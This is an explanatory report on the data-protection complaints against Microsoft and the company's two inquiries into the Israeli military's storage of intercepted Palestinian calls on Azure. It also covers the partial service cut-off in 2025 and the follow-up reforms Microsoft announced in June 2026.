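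Campaigners submitted a 25-page complaint on 3 December 2025 to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on regulating Microsoft because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) identifies the complainant as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, while AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) names Ekō, an organisation that campaigns against corporate abuses. Both reports quote the same reply from Microsoft, so they probably describe one complaint.

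The ICCL said it was acting for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and for people in the EU who often communicate with them. It alleged that Microsoft's processing had facilitated the killing of civilians in Gaza and continued to enable mass surveillance. Its evidence included screenshots from Microsoft's internal systems, supplied by whistleblowers who offered to answer the regulator's questions. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint asks the regulator to investigate Microsoft's processing of Israeli military and government data and stop any unlawful processing.

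The complainants also accused Microsoft of helping the ministry move surveillance files out of Europe after the Guardian's report. Microsoft replied that its customers own their data and that the transfer was the customer's choice.

The ICCL wants the regulator to consider a fine in the GDPR's upper tier, which goes up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its latest financial year at the time, so the maximum would be about $11.3 billion. The regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint.

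A year later, on 7 December 2026, Ekō and the Dutch human rights group The Rights Forum filed a complaint with the Dutch Data Protection Authority. They asked it to investigate and take enforcement action if it finds a breach, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The complaint centres on an app called Al-Munasseq rather than the call archive. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* explains that Palestinians must download the app to obtain permits to travel for work, family visits or medical care. Permit holders have to prove they have returned to the West Bank by taking a selfie with their phone's location service switched on.

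The two groups say the app gathers more personal data than it needs and shares it with Israeli intelligence, possibly including fingerprints and facial recognition data. Their evidence comes from a whistleblower inside Microsoft. Amnesty International examined it and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud services in the Netherlands. This supports the claim about where the data is processed, but not necessarily the claim that it is shared with intelligence agencies. The earlier Irish complaint covered the permit system as well as the phone calls, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. The Dutch complainants want the two regulators to work together.

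Caspar Veldkamp, the Dutch foreign minister when the call archive became public, promised to examine the role of data storage in the Netherlands. Joop reports that neither he nor his successors followed up.

Data protection law covers how Microsoft handled personal information but does not determine whether the company shares responsibility for what the military did with it. In *When Data Retention Kills Civilians*, Katsoni (2026) examines when international law could hold a private company responsible for storing data that a state misuses abroad. Katsoni treats it as established that data on Azure contributed to unlawful detentions and to strikes that killed civilians. The public evidence so far is weaker than that, because it consists mainly of anonymous officers' general descriptions of how they used the archive.

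## Microsoft's inquiries and the services it cut off

Microsoft's contracts let it suspend customers who break its rules, so it could act against the call archive without waiting for a court or regulator. In September 2025 it disabled some of the services that the Israeli military rented. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that the Guardian called this the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the military since the war began. Microsoft had investigated the military's use of its products four months earlier and reported no breach.

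### What the terms forbid

All customers of Microsoft's online services agree to an acceptable use policy. The current version forbids illegal use and use "to violate the rights of others", but does not mention surveillance. Customers who buy AI services, such as translation or access to GPT-4, must also follow a code of conduct with much more specific rules. They may not conduct unlawful surveillance, or any ongoing surveillance of people through their personal data without their valid consent. They must also ensure appropriate human oversight of any AI application whose decisions could injure someone or affect their human rights.

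Plain storage is not an AI service, so the stricter code does not obviously cover it. Keeping recordings on Azure would break the acceptable use policy only if it was illegal or violated the callers' rights. The Israeli military says its work with civilian companies follows international law. Transcribing or translating the recordings with Azure's AI tools would seem to break the consent rule even if Israeli law allowed the interception. Microsoft reads its general terms more broadly, and said in August 2025 that they prohibit storing phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians.

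Microsoft issued this version of the code of conduct in February 2025, when it merged several older codes, so the wording is not reliable evidence of what Unit 8200 agreed to in 2022. But customers must follow the latest version, and this one was in force when Microsoft announced the results of both its inquiries. One of the broadest rules bars any use that "can inflict harm on individuals". If Microsoft applied this literally, an army could hardly use translated intercepts to plan an attack. Microsoft has not explained in its statements about Israel how it applies the rule to military customers.

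Microsoft can limit a customer's AI services once it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer has broken the rules, so it doesn't need proof. It also promises to suspend services only as far as reasonably necessary and to give notice first unless the matter is urgent.

### The first inquiry

Some of the pressure for an investigation came from current and former employees, who campaigned under the name No Azure for Apartheid to end Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. The press reports of early 2025 added to their case. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and of additional fact-finding by an outside firm, which it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken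 the terms.

Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It added that militaries usually use their own software or defence suppliers' products for surveillance and similar operations, and that it had not supplied such software to the ministry.

These gaps do not explain why the reviewers missed the call archive, which the military reportedly kept on Microsoft's servers. Some of the supporting evidence Microsoft found that September concerned how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Cloud companies need such records to bill customers, so Microsoft presumably had most of them in May. The reviewers may have focused more on physical harm in Gaza than on surveillance, or employees who knew about the project may not have told them.

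The finding about harm is also weaker than it sounds, because an invoice doesn't show whether a translated call led to a strike or an officer ignored it.

In the same statement, Microsoft disclosed that it had given the Israeli government emergency support beyond its commercial contracts in the weeks after 7 October 2023 to help rescue hostages. The company said it had supervised the work closely, approving some requests and refusing others, to protect the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza. It did not describe any of the requests. The episode shows that Microsoft could review individual military requests when it chose to, which is far more control than it appears to have had over ordinary subscriptions.

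Four days after the statement, protesters gathered outside Microsoft's developer conference in Seattle. Others disrupted speeches inside, including one by Nadella, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

### The second inquiry

On 15 August 2025, nine days after the Guardian described the call archive, Microsoft announced a second inquiry. It hired the American law firm Covington & Burling, with a consulting firm providing technical help. Microsoft said the new allegations were precise enough to need a "full and urgent review" and promised to publish the factual findings.

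Covington reviewed Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It did not open any files that the ministry kept on Azure.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and usage records | How much storage and which AI services a subscription used, and in which country | What the files contained |
| Emails, messages and internal documents | What Microsoft's staff knew or expected | What the customer did without telling them |
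| Interviews with employees | What staff saw and are willing to report | What they did not see or may not discuss |
| The customer's files, which Covington did not open | Whether they were phone calls, and whose | How officers used a call after listening to it |

Microsoft defends this restriction on looking at customers' files as a matter of privacy, and the argument has some force. Hospitals and banks also rent cloud storage, and few of them would trust a company that searched their files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But without looking at the files, Microsoft can't confirm for itself that a customer is storing intercepted calls, so it has to rely on indirect evidence or on what journalists, whistleblowers and the customer tell it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded part of this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

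Microsoft may have been able to solve the problem. Its terms allow it to run automated checks for misuse on its AI services, and it could have asked the ministry to let an independent auditor inspect the stored files. Microsoft does not mention trying either in its public accounts of the inquiry.

### What Microsoft disabled

Smith announced the decision to employees on 25 September 2025, while Covington's review was still under way. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

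Smith did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not tell the AP whether it was Unit 8200, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. He said Microsoft was acting "to ensure compliance" with its terms, but did not say outright that the ministry had broken them. Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, cites the Guardian's report that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials the previous week that Unit 8200 had violated the terms by storing surveillance data on Azure.

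The two elements that Smith confirmed do not establish mass surveillance, since a ministry could store a lot of data in the Netherlands and use translation tools for other reasons. Microsoft has not published any other evidence, but it probably had some. It is unlikely to have cut off part of a major customer's service over storage volumes alone, and the leaked documents suggest that its engineers expected audio files.

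Most of Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military continued after the cut-off. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid and one of more than a dozen Microsoft employees who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, called the cut-off a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that it covered only a small subset of services to one unit. The AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, which would leave the ban with little effect. The company did not answer.

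### What the cut-off achieved

The military had probably moved the archive before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources said that the military hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August article, and that it might be going to Amazon Web Services. Ynetnews reported that neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. According to Fabian and All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*, military officials told Israeli reporters that Unit 8200 had backed up its data and lost nothing.

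The unit had plenty of time to copy the archive. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. Copying the archive's reported maximum of 8,000 terabytes would take about seven and a half days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which large cloud customers can rent. Microsoft could have frozen the accounts in August, but that would have meant acting on a newspaper's allegations before investigating them and risking disruption to other work on the same accounts.

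The unit did lose access to some of Azure's processing power and AI tools. An Israeli security official told the AP that this caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), however, suggested that the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza could become less efficient for a while. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, moving to a new provider could take months because the unit would have to transfer the data, adapt to another platform and retrain its staff. Officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the unit could have backed up its data safely and still been slower to analyze it.

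None of the reporting suggests that the interception of Palestinian calls stopped. The cut-off seems to have raised the programme's cost and ended Microsoft's involvement in at least part of it, without giving the people recorded any control over the recordings.

### Reactions in Israel and from human rights groups

Many Israelis saw the decision as a betrayal. Ynetnews described a widespread feeling that Unit 8200's veterans had done more for Microsoft's cybersecurity business than the company had done for Israel. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, raised a more substantial complaint about dependence, warning that a foreign company's compliance staff could one day disable command systems or missile alerts. Google's and Amazon's local data centres would not prevent this, because both companies also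 have acceptable use rules.

The op-ed overstates what happened to Unit 8200, which had warning and kept its data. The general worry is harder to dismiss, since a sudden cut-off during an operation could endanger soldiers and civilians. When reporters asked more than two months before the cut-off, a senior cyber defence officer said the army was "of course" prepared for American companies to stop supplying it.

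Berger accepts that technology companies may be the only effective check on a surveillance programme when courts and officials defer to the security services. But he asks how far Microsoft's objection extends. If the company opposed the surveillance itself, and not only storing the results on its servers, it might also have to consider whether the unit should keep Word, Excel and Windows. Berger wants companies to publish clear rules in advance and to be extremely cautious about cutting off a security agency that stores data with them.

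Human rights groups thought the cut-off was too narrow. Deborah Brown, who works on technology and rights at Human Rights Watch, called it "an important first step" in the organisation's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Human Rights Watch and five other groups had written to Microsoft the day after Smith's announcement, asking it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end any that contributed to abuses. Amnesty International also wanted Microsoft to turn its words into "meaningful measures" quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that signed the letter, sent similar demands to Google and Amazon, and reported in October 2025 that neither had given a substantive reply.

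More than 60 shareholders filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well it checks for human rights risks, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shareholders call for review of ties to Israel*. They did not ask Microsoft to end the contracts, but they argued that its checks appeared ineffective. That is a fair criticism of the first inquiry, which cleared the ministry less than three months before the Guardian's article.

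### The Israeli subsidiary and headquarters

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales and marketing subsidiary, would leave after four years. Globes linked his departure to an investigation by Microsoft's global management. Several weeks earlier, a team had visited Israel to examine the department that sold to the ministry, and questioned whether local managers were fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. According to Globes, the investigation also covered military units other than Unit 8200.

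Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also attributes the departure to the investigation, but Microsoft declined to comment to either outlet and has not publicly given this reason. Globes wrote that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli business, but company sources denied this to Ynetnews. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported instead that Haimovich had temporarily moved to manage the French branch. His successor, Amsterdam, had led the chipmaker Nvidia's Israeli business for almost a decade.

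If local managers did hide how the ministry was using Azure, that would only partly explain why the first inquiry found nothing, because the leaked records of Nadella's 2021 meeting with Unit 8200 show that headquarters already knew it would be hosting a spy agency's data. *Microsoft Israel manager leaves following campaign against company's IDF collaboration*, published by the left-wing American outlet People's World, reports that some employees also doubted that the investigation of Haimovich gave a complete account.

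EFF took the departure as a sign that people could lose their jobs for breaking Microsoft's human rights commitments. It praised Microsoft for doing more than Google or Amazon, but objected that outsiders had to infer this. Microsoft still had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. On 7 May 2026, EFF and four other groups wrote to the company again. They complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that Microsoft had neither released the findings of Covington's completed review nor answered their earlier questions.

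### The June 2026 summary

Microsoft published its final account four weeks later, on 4 June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings "remain the same" as in September 2025. The company did not publish Covington's report and described the findings in only a few sentences.

The summary also says that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but not how the ministry responded. Microsoft cites press reports for the ministry's apparent plan to move the data to a competitor, although its own records would presumably show when the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands fell. As The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out, the summary does not mention Haimovich. It also omits the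 other military units that Globes said Microsoft had examined.

Microsoft also does not say in the summary whether the archive contributed to airstrikes. In May 2025, it said its terms forbade any use that inflicts harm on people. A year later, it gave mass surveillance of civilians as its example of a forbidden use, and neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier finding that there was no evidence of harm.

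The company announced five changes, based on Covington's suggestions and its own ideas:

- It will improve its human rights checks before signing contracts for national security work.
- It will review how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States.
- It will periodically reconsider how its policies apply when a project grows or a conflict begins.
- It will give employees more guidance on what customers may do and when to raise questions.
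- It has opened a channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The change on clearances could matter most in a case like this one. Microsoft said only that it would look more closely at clearances in "certain countries" and make sure employees understood the requirements. Davies and Abraham (2026) also drew attention to this change in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. An employee with an Israeli clearance may be unable to tell colleagues abroad what a secret project involves, so headquarters would depend on people who are not free to answer its questions. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the inquiry had considered whether employees in Israel felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military.

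Regular reviews could also have helped, since the archive had been on Azure for about three years before the Guardian reported on it. But none of the five changes would let Microsoft or an independent auditor check what a customer stores. If another intelligence agency built a similar archive, the company would still depend on indirect signs and on employees willing to speak up.

A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to use their power, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (1 July 2026).

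### The contract due for renewal

The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. It cited estimates that the military's computing units had already moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Neither side appears to have announced a renewal by early December.

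A smaller contract would partly meet the campaigners' demand that Microsoft stop supplying the military, but largely because the military was leaving. Globes believes that Amazon and Google have agreed to terms that let the government collect data more freely and make it harder for the companies to cancel. If so, the military's next cloud provider would have less power to cut off services, as Microsoft did in September 2025.
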